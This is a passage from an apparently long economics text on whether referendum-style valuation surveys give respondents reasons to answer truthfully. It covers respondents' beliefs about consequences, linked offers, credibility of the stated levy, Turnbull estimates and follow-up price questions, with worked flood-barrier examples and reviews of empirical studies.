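Rondeau and Vossler (2024) review this research in *Incentive compatibility and respondent beliefs* and are more optimistic about wording. They conclude that the information in a survey can significantly change whether people think the survey matters, and that taking beliefs into account can improve the estimates. They criticize how researchers measure those beliefs, because the usual questions capture only part of what the theory requires and the answers are hard to interpret.

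A voter's incentive to be truthful depends on whether that voter's own answer could change the outcome, but survey questions often measure something else. Zawojska, Gastineau and colleagues, in *Measuring policy consequentiality perceptions in stated preference surveys*, found 37 published studies that measured belief in influence for goods with compulsory payment. Nearly half asked about the influence of the survey as a whole, and only seven asked purely about the respondent's own answer. The response scales ranged from three to eleven points, and researchers drew the line between believers and non-believers in different places. Of the 37 studies, 28 found that belief was significantly related to stated values, three found no significant relationship, and six didn't report whether there was one.

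Zawojska and colleagues asked about both kinds of influence in a 2018 survey of 2,023 people in France. The proposal was to build underwater turbines and pay for them through a compulsory charge on electricity bills. About 34% agreed both that the survey would influence the authorities and that their own response could affect the survey's result. Another 9% believed only in the survey's influence and 8% only in their own. Each belief helped to predict how people voted, so the usual question, which covers only one of them, leaves out relevant information. Unlike the wetlands study, this one found signs that unmeasured traits affect both beliefs and votes.

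### Misreading the rules

Someone may be sure that their answer counts but be wrong about how it affects the outcome. Economists call the rules that turn answers into outcomes the game form. According to Rondeau and Vossler, studies generally don't measure the other beliefs that truthful voting depends on, so researchers often can't tell whether respondents recognise the rules they face.

Respondents can be badly wrong about how much support a project needs and still have a reason to vote truthfully, because truth is the best strategy at any threshold. The French survey asked people what share of yes votes the authorities would need before going ahead, with options ranging from under 20% to over 80%. Someone who thinks the authorities need 90% support may see little chance of influencing them, but still can't gain by voting falsely.

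Other mistakes change which vote is best for the respondent. If D thinks the levy is a request for donations, it should vote yes to a barrier it wouldn't pay for. If B thinks the council will read a yes as support for a bigger, more expensive barrier, it may vote no to one it wants. Asking whether the survey matters wouldn't reveal either mistake, since D and B both think it does. Rondeau and Vossler propose going through the conditions for truthful voting and asking respondents what they believe about each one.

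They also point out that most surveys don't use an incentive-compatible procedure. The wetlands study reviewed 45 earlier surveys that compared willingness to pay with willingness to accept. In 91% of them, the comparison relied entirely on methods other than a single yes-or-no choice, and 73% used only payments that people could avoid. Under rules like these, convincing respondents that their answers count gives them more reason to misreport.

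## Keeping the offer separate from every other offer

Voters who know they will have to pay and that their votes count can still have a reason to vote against their true preferences if they expect another offer. Household C, for example, may reject a flood barrier it wants at $100, hoping to be offered it later for less. Independence of offers, the condition that a vote not affect any other proposal, rules this out.

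Voters also have to believe that the offer is separate from any other. If C expects the council to make another offer later, C may vote no even though the council has no such plan. Everyone still has a reason to vote truthfully if the council does plan another offer but nobody suspects it.

### A school budget that comes back smaller

In many American school districts, the voting rules make another offer likely. The school board proposes a budget and a tax rate. If voters reject them, the board can propose a smaller budget, as long as it is above the fallback, the amount the district spends if voters approve nothing.

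Suppose the fallback budget is $40 million, the board proposes $100 million, and everyone knows that if voters reject it, the board will make one last proposal of $80 million. One voter's ideal budget is $75 million, and the voter likes a budget less the further it is from that amount in either direction. This voter prefers $100 million, which is $25 million too high, to $40 million, which is $35 million too low. But $80 million is only $5 million too high, so the voter should reject the first proposal and then approve the second.

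The same is true of everyone whose ideal budget is between 70 and 90. They prefer 100 to 40, but they like 80 better than either. If they expect 80 to pass, the first vote is a choice between 100 and 80. Anyone who reads it as a choice between 100 and 40 will underestimate support for the larger budget. The second vote doesn't have this problem because no third proposal follows it.

The voter at 75 takes a risk by voting no, since the second proposal might also fail. Let q be the chance that a defeat leads to a budget of 80 rather than 40. Voting no then leaves the voter 5q + 35(1 − q) away from the ideal on average, compared with 25 if the first proposal passes. Voting no is better if q is more than one third.

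Carson, Groves and Machina, in their EPA workshop paper, cite Romer and Rosenthal (1978), *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, for the school-board rules. Romer and Rosenthal's own model has only one vote, and they use it to study how much power that vote gives to whoever writes the proposal. They assume that the board wants to spend as much as it can. If the voter at 75 decides the result and the fallback is 40, the board can get 110 approved, because 40 and 110 are equally far from 75. With a fallback of zero it could get 150, and with a fallback of 60 only 90. As long as the fallback is below what the middle voter wants, a lower fallback leads to a larger approved budget.

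So a true take-it-or-leave-it offer gives voters a reason to vote truthfully, but it also lets the board take advantage of them. The voter at 75 would do better if the board had to come back with 80.

Oregon provided a test of the theory. The state based each district's fallback on its 1916 tax base, increased by 6% a year, so some districts had a fallback of zero. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" raised the fallback to at least the previous year's spending. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that this sharply limited boards' ability to win approval for large budgets by using the fallback as a threat.

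Oregon voters also had good reason to expect another offer. Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that voted on school budgets in 1971. Voters approved the first proposal in 69 of them, the second in 25, the third in 13 and the fourth in 4. Every district that rejected its first budget therefore approved a later one.

Those defeats don't prove that anyone was holding out for a smaller budget. Ladha and colleagues assume, following Romer and Rosenthal's *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), that voters ignore the possibility of another proposal. Even with such voters, a board that can't predict turnout does best to propose a high budget first and lower it after each defeat, because the high budget will pass if enough supporters happen to turn out.

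### Waiting for a better deal

If the street by the river votes down the $100 levy, the council might propose a $70 levy and find the rest of the money elsewhere, or the county might build the barrier for free. A household that wants the barrier at $100 therefore has to weigh a certain gain now against a chance of a bigger gain later.

| Household | Gain at $100 | Votes no if the chance of a $70 levy after a defeat is above | Votes no if the chance of a free barrier after a defeat is above |
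|---|---|---|---|
| A | $80 | 73% | 44% |
| B | $50 | 63% | 33% |
| C | $10 | 25% | 9% |

C switches first because it has least to lose, and its switch alone defeats the barrier. D and E vote no in any case.

A researcher who takes these votes at face value will underestimate what the barrier is worth. If a defeat has a chance q of bringing a levy that is d dollars lower, a household should vote yes only if its value exceeds the current levy by more than

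d × q ÷ (1 − q).

With a 25% chance of a $30 discount, this comes to $10, so every estimated value is $10 too low. With a 50% chance, it is $30 too low. For a free barrier, d is the whole $100 levy, and even a 10% chance lowers the estimates by $11.

This formula covers only people who expect something better after a defeat. If passing the proposal brings an extra benefit, the error goes the other way. Suppose the county has promised each household on the street $50 worth of free sandbags if the street votes for the barrier. D should now vote yes, because it would lose $40 on the barrier but gain $50 in sandbags.

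A rival plan for the same good can also act as another offer. Richer (1995), in *Willingness to Pay for Desert Protection*, used a referendum-style survey to value a plan to restrict the uses of 6.9 million acres of California desert, with three new national parks and 76 new wilderness areas. Richer estimated that Californians would pay between $177 million and $448 million a year for the plan, assuming that people who didn't return the questionnaire would get no benefit. According to Carson, Groves and Machina, the estimates depended on what respondents learned about how likely a different plan was if this one failed.

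The direction of the error depends on the rival plan. People who prefer the rival have a reason to reject the plan on offer. But people who want no restrictions might vote for a mild plan to prevent a stricter one. A researcher would have to know what each respondent expected to correct for this.

Votes on unrelated projects can also become linked if voters trade them. Suppose the street is also voting on a playground. After paying for it, A would be $30 better off, D $20 and E $80, while B and C would each be $50 worse off. If everyone votes truthfully, both projects pass by three to two. C gains $10 from the barrier and loses $50 on the playground, while D loses $40 on the barrier and gains $20 from the playground. Both can do better by agreeing that C will vote against the barrier and D against the playground. Both projects then fail, which saves C $40 and D $20. The street as a whole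 loses $50, because the barrier was worth $20 more than it cost and the playground $30 more.

A secret ballot makes this deal hard to enforce. C can promise to vote against the barrier and then vote for it, and is better off doing so whatever D does. In a legislature, members can usually see how the others voted, so breaking a promise has consequences. Romer and Rosenthal leave vote trading out of their model and note that the opportunity for it may differ significantly between legislatures and referendums.

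### The guides for New Mexico

Carson, Groves and Machina use linked offers to explain why support for the well-water guides in Cummings and Taylor's experiment fell steadily as the vote became more likely to be binding.

The voters were in Georgia and the families in New Mexico, and Carson, Groves and Machina doubt that the voters saw the vote as their only chance to help. People in the hypothetical vote could have thought the experimenters were testing whether a fundraising drive would work, and said yes to encourage it. People in the real vote could have expected some other group to pay, and said no even if they thought the guides were worth $10.

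If the vote has some chance of binding, voters have both motives at once. A yes vote mostly encourages fundraisers and probably costs the voter nothing when that chance is low, but it probably means paying for something that others might have paid for when the chance is high. The yes share should therefore fall gradually as the chance rises.

This explanation is reasonable, but it depends on beliefs that Carson, Groves and Machina assumed voters held and did not measure. Taylor's later experiment also counts against part of it, because the gap between hypothetical and real votes hardly changed when no other group could pay for the same guides. That experiment compared a payment that was certain with no payment, so it doesn't show whether the decline between those two conditions would also have persisted.

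### A ticket stub that might be free

In their ticket-stub experiment in Tucson, Carson and colleagues also deliberately linked offers. They paid participants $10 and brought them from the card show to a room next door. The public good was "Mr. Twister", a small metal box with a handle. If a group voted to fund it, the experimenter turned the handle and gave everyone a stub from Cal Ripken's record-breaking game.

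The stub suited the experiment because people couldn't easily get one elsewhere. One of the researchers had gone to the game and collected the stubs in and around the ballpark. Only one of the more than 400 participants had seen such a stub before, though one reportedly sold for over $40 near Baltimore.

In five of the treatments, a yes vote could lead only to paying $10 for the stub or getting nothing. In the other two, there was also a chance of getting the stub free. If the vote passed, everyone got a stub, and the roll of a ten-sided die decided whether they had to pay for it.

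| If a majority votes yes | Yes votes | Share | A voter gains from a yes if the stub is worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays and gets a stub | 44 of 96 | 45.8% | $10 |
| 80% chance of that, otherwise nothing | 19 of 46 | 41.3% | $10 |
| 50% chance of that, otherwise nothing | 25 of 52 | 48.1% | $10 |
| 20% chance of that, otherwise nothing | 22 of 50 | 44.0% | $10 |
| Nothing happens (hypothetical vote) | 35 of 58 | 60.3% | No prediction |
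| Everyone gets a stub, with an 80% chance of paying | 32 of 55 | 58.2% | $8 |
| Everyone gets a stub, with a 20% chance of paying | 35 of 49 | 71.4% | $2 |

The last column applies to a voter who judges a gamble by its average result. Without the free stub, the chance that the vote binds doesn't affect the voter's choice. With the free stub, a lower chance of paying reduces the expected cost but not the benefit. A 20% chance of paying $10 costs $2 on average, so someone who values the stub at $5 should vote yes, though the same person should vote no in the first four treatments.

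These extra yes votes, such as one from someone who values the stub at $5, were honest answers to the offer that people actually faced. People were choosing between no stub and a stub at an uncertain price, so they still did best by voting for the option they preferred. Carson and colleagues call the votes untruthful, which is true only if the question is whether the stub is worth $10. A researcher who saw the $10 on the ballot and didn't know about the free stubs would wrongly conclude that everyone who voted yes valued the stub at $10 or more.

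The experiment also tested only one kind of link, in which passing the proposal brings something extra. Nobody in Tucson could hope for a cheaper stub by voting no, so the results don't show whether people will reject a proposal they like to get a better one, as the voter at 75 should.

### How strong the Tucson evidence is

These figures are from the 2004 draft. In the 2014 article, Carson and colleagues also conclude that the results are consistent with the theory.

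The free stub had the clearest effect. Across the two treatments that offered one, 67 of 104 people (64.4%) voted yes, compared with 110 of 244 (45.1%) across the four treatments that could bind but offered no free stub. If the free stub made no difference, a gap this large would occur by chance about once in a thousand experiments.

The evidence that the yes share falls as the chance of paying rises is weaker. The difference between 71.4% and 58.2% is in the predicted direction, but chance alone would produce one at least that large about 8% of the time. The draft also reports a regression as a test of the decline, for which the equivalent figure is 2.6% (a p-value of 0.026). However, the regression enters a zero for everyone who had no chance of a free stub, and its positive coefficient implies that yes votes increase with the chance of paying. The regression therefore reflects the difference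 between having and not having a free stub, which the simpler comparison had already established.

For the four treatments without a free stub, the p-value is 0.92, so the differences between them are smaller than chance would usually produce. But the groups were small. If the true yes share were 15 percentage points higher when the vote had a 20% chance of binding than when it was certain to bind, comparing those two groups would detect the difference only about four times in ten.

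Whether the gap between hypothetical and binding votes is statistically significant also depends on pooling. The p-value is 0.037 when the hypothetical vote is compared with all 244 people whose vote might bind, but about 0.08 when it is compared with only the 96 whose vote was certain to bind. Pooling is reasonable if the chance of binding makes no difference to how people vote, but the experiment was supposed to test that.

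Another weakness is that each treatment may have had its own session, since the draft lists seven session times and seven treatments. If so, anything unusual about a session's hour or room could have affected everyone in that treatment, but the tests treat every vote as independent. The researchers assigned people to treatments at random, but some couldn't come at the time they were given. Adjusting for participants' characteristics didn't change the results much. People with higher incomes were more likely to vote yes, which suggests that participants took the cost seriously.

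Carson and colleagues say that Cummings and Taylor's results closely resemble those from their own treatments with a free stub. This shows that linked offers could have caused the decline in Georgia, but not that they did. In Tucson the experimenters announced the free stub and explained it with examples, whereas voters in Georgia would have had to imagine another source of money. A better test would offer the guides at several probabilities that the vote is binding and rule out outside funding.

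### Whether a government can make a final offer

An experimenter can pack up the metal box and leave, but a council that wants a flood barrier will still want one after losing a vote, and so may the next council. A council can call an offer its last whether or not that is true, so residents who have seen earlier "last" offers come back have no reason to believe it.

The law can make the promise more believable. Oregon allowed at most eight school-budget elections a year, so the last one allowed was a final offer for that year. Some districts that failed to pass a budget closed their schools for several months, a harsh outcome that made the fallback believable. Even then, the same board would propose another budget the following year.

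Good intentions can make commitment harder. Silva (2020), in *Should the government provide public goods if it cannot commit?*, studies a benevolent ruler who asks people what a project is worth to them and then decides whether to build it and whom to charge. The ruler would like to get honest answers by threatening not to build unless people admit to high values. But the threat doesn't work, because people know that a benevolent ruler will build the project anyway if their answers reveal a way to do it that leaves everyone better off.

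Silva compares this ruler with a group of neighbours who talk first and then make voluntary contributions. The neighbours can leave a worthwhile project unbuilt, because each may refuse to pay if the others refuse, so for them the threat of getting nothing is real. Silva proves that the neighbours can achieve any outcome the ruler can, as long as it leaves nobody worse off, and gives examples of outcomes that only the neighbours can achieve. The proof also assumes that the ruler dislikes inequality. It doesn't cover the $100 levy, because that leaves D and E worse off, but a kind council has a similar problem. If residents know that it lowers the levy for those who say they can't afford it, more of them will vote no.

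A survey researcher has even less control, because a questionnaire can't bind the government. The researcher can describe a single plan, explain why no other is under consideration and ask respondents whether they believe the explanation. Carson and Groves think that a question that gives people no reason to be truthful can still be informative if the researcher works out which way the answers are likely to be wrong. For linked offers, the researcher needs to know what people expect to happen after a yes and after a no.

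Many real referendums narrow a policymaker's options without picking one. Shareholders may vote on a ceiling for executive pay and leave the details to the board. In Italy, voters can repeal a law without choosing what replaces it. Heese (2026) studies votes like these in *Referenda and Partial Commitment in Policy Making*.

In Heese's main model, everyone wants the policy that is best for all, but each voter has only a little information about which one that is. Restricting the policymaker too much can then do harm. Suppose the policymaker may choose an ambitious policy only if more than 85% vote yes. Even when that policy is best, perhaps only 60% of voters have information that favours it. If people vote according to their information, the policymaker can tell from the result that the ambitious policy is right, but isn't allowed to choose it. Separately, voters who think the policymaker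 is too cautious may vote yes even when their own information favours no, to force the policymaker to choose the ambitious policy.

If the policymaker commits to nothing, voters may ignore the question and the policymaker may learn nothing. Heese finds that partial commitment is safest, with a vote that can block or authorise only one extreme option. In one such vote, a no keeps the status quo, while a yes requires some change but lets the policymaker decide which. When there are many options, the result is close to what full information would give, even in the worst case.

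This arrangement would be a poor way to find out what the barrier is worth to C. If a yes allowed the council to build any barrier at any levy, C would have to guess what the council would choose. C wants the barrier at $100 but not at $120, so C's vote would depend on that guess. Heese's policymaker can keep this discretion because the voters are asked whether a policy is a good idea, not whether it is worth a particular sum to each of them.

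## Setting a levy that voters believe

A council that can make a believable final offer still has to choose the levy. If the barrier will cost each household $100, a vote at $100 shows whether most households would pay that much, but not what the barrier is worth in total. Survey researchers therefore ask randomly chosen groups about different levies, a method that Richard Bishop and Thomas Heberlein introduced in 1979. Most of those levies can't be the project's real cost, and many respondents don't believe them.

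### From yes votes to an average value

Suppose a council surveys a large district about a flood barrier, using four random groups and four levies.

| Levy | Share voting yes | Share of households with a value from this levy up to the next |
|---|---|---|
| $0 (not asked) | – | 30% |
| $50 | 70% | 25% |
| $100 | 45% | 15% |
| $200 | 30% | 10% |
| $400 | 20% | 20% (no upper limit) |

Since 70% would pay $50 but only 45% would pay $100, about 25% must have values between the two. A cautious researcher counts all of them at $50, the bottom of their range, and treats the other ranges the same way. The average value is then at least

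0.30 × $0 + 0.25 × $50 + 0.15 × $100 + 0.10 × $200 + 0.20 × $400 = $127.50.

Economists call this the Turnbull estimate. The median lies between $50 and $100, because the yes share falls below 50% somewhere between those levies. If the real cost is $100 per household, voters reject the barrier by 55% to 45%, although it is worth at least $127.50 per household on average.

The households that would pay $400 account for $80 of the $127.50, and nobody knows how much more they would pay. If their values average $1,000, the district's average is at least $247.50. This problem is common. Whitehead, Haab and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation*, reconstructed 120 data sets from 51 articles. On average, 23% of people still said yes at or near the highest levy. The Turnbull estimate averaged 332 across those data sets, which mix currencies, while two methods that extend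 the curve past the highest levy averaged over 1,000. Another common formula gave a negative average value in 18% of cases.

The samples are also small for this purpose. The average data set had 433 respondents, seven levies and about 71 people per levy. In 22% of the comparisons between levies, more people said yes to the higher one. With 71 people at each of the four levies in the district, the Turnbull estimate would have a margin of error of about $23. *Referendum contingent valuation estimates* shows with simulated samples that luck in who gets which levy is enough to produce surprisingly different values.

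Researchers therefore choose levies that some people will accept and others refuse. *Estimating the economic value of ultrafine particles information* (2021), a Korean study of a system for monitoring very fine air pollution, used a pilot survey of 455 people to set the amounts. The researchers then asked about 1,000 others whether they would pay one of those amounts in extra income tax each year for five years. A pilot like this helps to find suitable levies, but it can't show what the system would cost.

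### When the council averages the answers

John Horowitz, an economist who discussed Carson, Groves and Machina's paper at the EPA workshop, pointed out that a respondent's best answer depends on what the government will do with the votes. Suppose everyone will pay $100 if the district builds the barrier, and the council will build it if the estimated average value is high enough. B, who values the barrier at $150, gets a survey question about a levy of $200. The truthful answer is no, but B does better to say yes, because a yes raises the estimated average and B would pay only $100 for something worth $150. D, who values the barrier at $60, does better to say no to a levy of $50, because D would have to pay $100.

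If everyone reasoned this way, the 45% of households with values above $100 would vote yes at every levy and the rest would vote no. The Turnbull estimate would be 45% of the highest levy, or $180. A researcher who had chosen $1,000 as the highest levy would get $450 from the same households.

Carson, Groves and Machina acknowledge this gap in a footnote. If the government adds up the amounts people accept, their argument depends on the assumption that each respondent expects to influence the decision only around the levy he or she was asked about.

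Horowitz's safest solution is to count only the votes at the real levy and build if a majority of them are yes. B's answer about $200 then has no effect, so B can't gain by lying. This works even if the council learns the real cost after the survey, as long as it does so before deciding. But the council has to ignore the answers of three-quarters of its respondents, and it will reject the district's barrier despite the $127.50.

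Another solution is to charge each household the levy it was asked about. One household could then owe $50 and an identical neighbour $400, which Horowitz thinks is probably politically unacceptable. He also thinks the government should not hide its method, because citizens in an open society should know how their government makes decisions. Neighbours who compared questionnaires would notice the different levies anyway.

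### Expecting a different bill

Respondents who never think about averages may still expect to pay something other than the stated levy. Rheinberger and Schläpfer (2015), in *It's the Cost Credibility, Stupid!*, make this objection to Carson, Groves and List's claims about surveys. They accept the proof and the ticket-stub experiment, in which everyone knew the price was $10, but doubt that either result applies to surveys with random levies.

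Their model comes from Green, Jacowitz and colleagues (1998), in *Referendum contingent valuation, anchoring, and willingness to pay for public goods*. A household with value V expects to pay φ times whatever levy the survey states. It chooses a cut-off r and says yes to any levy up to r. Its expected gain is

a constant + (λ/N) × ∫₀ʳ (V − φc) g(c) dc.

The stated levy is c, g(c) is how likely the household thinks each levy is, N is the number of respondents, and λ measures how much the household thinks the survey matters. Raising the cut-off a little above r adds levies at which the household would gain V − φr. The household benefits from raising it until φr reaches V, so the best cut-off is V/φ.

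A household that values the barrier at $100 and expects to pay half the stated levy (φ = 0.5) will therefore accept levies up to $200. If it expects to pay five times the stated levy, it will refuse anything above $20. Rheinberger and Schläpfer suggest that a poor and a wealthy household, respectively, might hold roughly these beliefs about a project funded through income tax.

The belief λ multiplies the whole integral, so it doesn't affect the cut-off unless λ is zero. Persuading people that the survey matters will therefore not correct the error.

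If everyone expected to pay double the stated levy, the researcher could double the estimate. When expectations differ, the errors don't cancel out. Suppose two households both value the barrier at $100, but one expects to pay double the stated levy and the other expects to pay half. Their cut-offs are $50 and $200, which average $125.

Flores and Strong (2004), in *Stated Preference Analysis of Public Goods*, model disbelief differently. In their version, people guess the cost from the description of the project and then revise the guess when they see the levy:

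expected cost = w × stated levy + (1 − w) × first guess.

The weight w is close to 1 for someone who trusts the survey and close to 0 for someone who trusts their own guess. Suppose a household guesses that it will pay $150 and gives that guess and the stated levy equal weight. If it values the barrier at $100, it will accept stated levies only up to $50, because a stated $50 makes it expect to pay $100. If it values the barrier at $200, it will accept stated levies up to $250. The votes therefore make values below $150 look too low and values above $150 look too high.

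When w is zero, the levy has no influence, so a household says yes to every levy if its value is above its own guess and no to every levy otherwise. Survey researchers call these patterns "yea-saying" and "nay-saying" and often attribute them to carelessness or a wish to please. Flores and Strong show that a careful respondent could produce them too. Such disbelief might also explain some of the yes votes at very high levies.

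Green and colleagues concluded that odd survey results probably came from anchoring, in which a figure in the question pulls people's own estimates towards it, rather than from incentives. Their experiments showed the familiar gap between answers to yes-or-no questions and answers to questions that let people name an amount, but the same gap appeared when people estimated facts and had no bill to avoid. Anchoring can make votes less sensitive to the levy by changing what people think the barrier is worth. Disbelief can have the same effect by changing what they think it will cost, so the votes alone don't show which is the cause.

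### How many people disbelieve the levy

Champ, Flores and colleagues (2002), in *Contingent valuation and incentives*, asked people in Colorado about buying land near Boulder to keep it as open space, and whether they thought the tax would be the amount stated. Flores and Strong (2007), in *Cost credibility and the stated preference analysis of public goods*, considered those answers along with the results of a survey on cleaning up mine contamination. Hwang (2024), in *Subjective perceptions about benefit and cost levels in contingent valuation*, ran the largest recent test, surveying Floridians about restoring wetlands in Tampa Bay.

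| Survey | Stated levies | Expected to pay more | Expected to pay the stated levy | Expected to pay less | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open space (Champ and colleagues) | $10–$140 | 38% | 58% | 4% | – |
| Mine clean-up (Flores and Strong) | $17–$270 | 63% | About a third | The rest | – |
| Wetlands (Hwang) | $50–$1,200 | 15% | 37% | 26% | 22% |

Rheinberger and Schläpfer suspected that respondents would doubt the levy more when the range of levies was wider. The wetlands survey had the widest range, and only 37% expected to pay the stated levy, though its "I don't know" option explains part of the difference. In Colorado, most doubters expected to pay more than the stated levy, which makes the estimated values too low. In Florida, doubters more often expected to pay less, perhaps because $950 or $1,200 seemed an implausible charge for restoring one bay's wetlands.

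Champ and colleagues also tested two kinds of donation. Only 37% of the people asked about an ordinary donation believed the stated amount, compared with 58% in the referendum. The referendum also got more yes answers, which is surprising because people have an incentive to over-promise donations. Disbelief may have worked against that incentive, since half of the donation group expected to be asked for more money than the survey stated.

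Hwang's respondents considered a project to restore about 15,000 acres, with a one-time charge on their federal tax return. Counting people who preferred not to vote, 75% said yes at $50, 62% at $300, 58% at $650, 63% at $950 and 61% at $1,200. Quadrupling the levy from $300 to $1,200 barely changed the share voting yes, as Flores and Strong's model would predict if many people were ignoring the levy. The results would look similar if people weren't paying much attention to the price.

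Many respondents also doubted the benefits. About 31% of those who voted thought the project would restore less wetland than promised, and only 27% accepted both the stated acreage and the stated levy. Hwang's estimates of value for people with other beliefs were up to 61% higher or 82% lower than for this 27%, depending on the beliefs.

Those figures probably don't show the effect of disbelief alone. As in the Quebec wetlands survey, people formed their own beliefs and reported them after voting. Someone who has just agreed to pay $1,200 may find it comforting to think the real bill will be smaller. A better test would give a random half of the respondents good evidence for the size of the levy, such as an engineer's estimate.

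### Truthful answers to a different question

Suppose a researcher surveys A about the $100 levy, but A expects the council to overspend and charge $250. A values the barrier at $180, so A votes no. The researcher wrongly concludes that the barrier is worth less than $100 to A. A hasn't lied, because at the price A expects, A would be better off without the barrier.

Carson, Groves and Machina therefore hold that respondents must believe the levy for their votes to be interpreted correctly, but not for truthful voting to be their best strategy. Respondents who expect a different project or price should vote on the one they expect. The same is true of real ballots and purchases. In a California survey that Carson and others published in 1994, people who thought the state would collect a supposedly one-time tax for several years were willing to pay less than similar people who didn't. Respondents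 who paid no taxes at the time were willing to pay more.

Rheinberger and Schläpfer call such answers strategic misrepresentation. That describes B, who expects to pay $100 but says yes to $200 to raise an average, but not A, who would give the same answer if the council asked about $250 directly. Flores and Strong's phrase "ask a silly question and get an answer to a completely different question" fits A better.

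A follow-up question could reveal the $250, since A has no reason to hide it, and the researcher could then analyse A's vote at that price. The same question might not work for B, because admitting what it expects to pay would reveal that it voted strategically.

The two sides agree more than the title of Rheinberger and Schläpfer's comment suggests. Carson and Groves also say that respondents shouldn't find extremely high or low prices plausible, and that they will answer using the cost they think is relevant. Neither side thinks the proof is wrong, but it shows that people vote truthfully on the price they expect, which is of limited use to a researcher who doesn't know that price.

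### When nobody is sure of the cost

People may accept $100 as the best estimate of the levy and still be unsure what they will pay. Carson, Groves and Machina show that the effect of this uncertainty on support depends on whether people have to commit before they learn the cost.

Uncertainty about the levy can change the result of a referendum. Suppose the levy on the street by the river is equally likely to be $60 or $140. A and B gain even at $140, so they still vote yes. C values the barrier at $110, so it will either gain $50 or lose $30. Its average gain is $10, the same as with a certain levy of $100, but if C would refuse a coin toss on those terms, it should vote no. The barrier then fails by two votes to three.

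Uncertainty about the levy won't turn a no vote into a yes for anyone who dislikes risk. A household that would refuse to pay exactly $100 will also refuse a gamble that costs $100 on average. Uncertainty can therefore only reduce support, so a survey will underestimate what the barrier would be worth at a known price.

Uncertainty about the amount increases support when people can decide whether to pay after learning it. If D values the barrier at $60, it has no use for a fund that will certainly ask for $100. If the fund might ask for only $40, D should encourage it, because D can refuse if the request turns out to be higher. Uncertainty can either raise or lower support for upgrading a campsite at an unknown fee, because campers can stay away if the fee is too high but can't have the old campsite back.

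For small levies, dislike of risk probably matters much less than an expected overrun. Few households would worry much about a $40 swing in a one-time bill. But if everyone on the street expected the levy to double to $200, A, B and C would all vote no. When the government doesn't know the cost, Horowitz recommends including the possible costs in the question, so that the researcher at least knows what gamble people are voting on.

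### Making the levy believable

The simplest remedy is to ask only about levies that the project might really require. Robert Johnston's Rhode Island water-supply survey used expert estimates to set a range of $125 to $425 a quarter. But a realistic range may be too narrow to show the whole spread of values. In Johnston's survey, the yes share fell from 65.3% at the lowest levy to 32.6% at the highest, which is enough to locate the median but leaves the values of the top third unknown.

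Flores and Strong's solution is to keep the project's cost fixed and vary who pays for it. If local taxpayers cover a share α of the total cost and the federal government covers the rest, each local taxpayer pays

α × (total cost ÷ local taxpayers) + (1 − α) × (total cost ÷ federal taxpayers).

For a $10 million project, the federal part comes to about 4 cents per person. With 50,000 local taxpayers, the local part is $200 each if they pay for everything, $100 if they pay half and $50 if they pay a quarter. Researchers can therefore give every respondent the same total cost and still vary the levy. *Estimating the economic benefits of acidic rock drainage clean up* (Strong and Flores, 2008) used cost shares to value three projects in Colorado's Snake River watershed.

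This works only where people would believe that the two governments might split the bill, as they often do for water projects. In this example, it also can't produce a levy above $200, so it can't show how far above that people's values go. And if people think the split is still open to negotiation, some who would pay $100 may vote no, hoping for a larger federal share.

Schläpfer has proposed stating the levy as a percentage increase in each person's income tax. A 2% increase is $40 for someone with a $2,000 tax bill and $200 for someone with a $10,000 bill. Both people can believe their levy because taxes work this way. An online survey can ask for each respondent's last tax bill and show the levy in dollars.

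Horowitz's comments suggest a serious problem with this approach. To estimate average values, the levy must be unrelated to people's preferences, so it can't vary with income. Suppose half of a district is rich and values the barrier at $300, and the other half is poor and values it at $50. At a 2% increase, the rich pay $200 and the poor pay $40, so everyone votes yes. A researcher who treated these levies as random would see 100% support at $200 and conclude that the average value was at least $200, when it is actually $175. The researcher could avoid the mistake by comparing only people with similar incomes, but their levies would be too similar for a useful comparison. Varying the percentage at random would help, but might make the levies unbelievable again.

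A researcher can also keep the random levies and ask people what they expect to pay, as Hwang did. This preserves the full range of levies, but the researcher needs each person's exact expected amount, not just "more" or "less", and some way to tell whether expectations influenced the vote or the vote influenced expectations.

At the EPA workshop, Carson advised that when believable levies don't go high enough, a survey should settle for estimating an average that counts nobody's value above the highest plausible levy. Suppose people in the district survey would find $400 absurd, so the council asks only about $50, $100 and $200. The Turnbull estimate falls from $127.50 to $87.50, and the survey no longer shows that a barrier costing $100 per household is worth building.

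## Asking more than one question

Each person in a single-vote survey reveals only whether the good is worth more or less to them than one levy, so the estimates are often poor. Whitehead and colleagues found that in 28% of their 120 data sets, a standard formula gave an average value that was negative or statistically indistinguishable from zero. *Choice-matching for incentive-compatible elicitation of stated preferences* (Zawojska and Krawczyk, 2026) cites a simulation in which about 125 people naming an amount gave as precise an average as 200 people casting one vote each.

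Researchers are therefore tempted to ask each person more than one question, but the extra questions can give people new reasons to misreport their values.

### A second price

Household C, which values the flood barrier at $110, refuses a levy of $150. The researcher then asks about $75. If C accepts, the researcher knows that C values the barrier at between $75 and $150, rather than only that the value is below $150. If a household accepts the first price, the researcher asks about a higher one. Economists call this a double-bounded question.

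C's truthful answer to the second question is yes, but it may well refuse again. The levy has just halved, so C might expect it to keep falling. C would gain $35 by accepting now and $72.50 if another refusal brought an offer of $37.50, so it should hold out if it thinks the chance of that offer is above 48%. Having just been quoted $150, C might also suspect that the council now plans a flimsier barrier or will send a second bill. Or C might average the two prices and expect to pay $112.50, which is $2.50 more than the barrier is worth to it. If C refuses for any of these reasons, the researcher will wrongly record a value below $75.

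Similar problems arise when the second price is higher. Carson and Groves point out that people may refuse it, even if the good is worth that much to them, because the first price suggested that the project could be done for less. Household A, which values the barrier at $180, might accept $75 and refuse $150 for this reason. Averaging has the opposite effect. A household that values the barrier at $130 should refuse $150, but will accept if it expects to pay the average of the two prices, $112.50. Bargaining therefore lowers the estimates whichever price comes first, while averaging lowers them when the second price is lower and raises them when it is higher.

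The answers show signs of such problems. *Estimation using contingent valuation data from a 'dichotomous choice with follow-up' questionnaire* drops the usual assumption that people have the same value in mind for both answers. It finds that the two values are highly correlated but "definitely not identical", and that treating them as identical can severely distort the estimates. These findings don't show whether people were bargaining, doubting the price or averaging.

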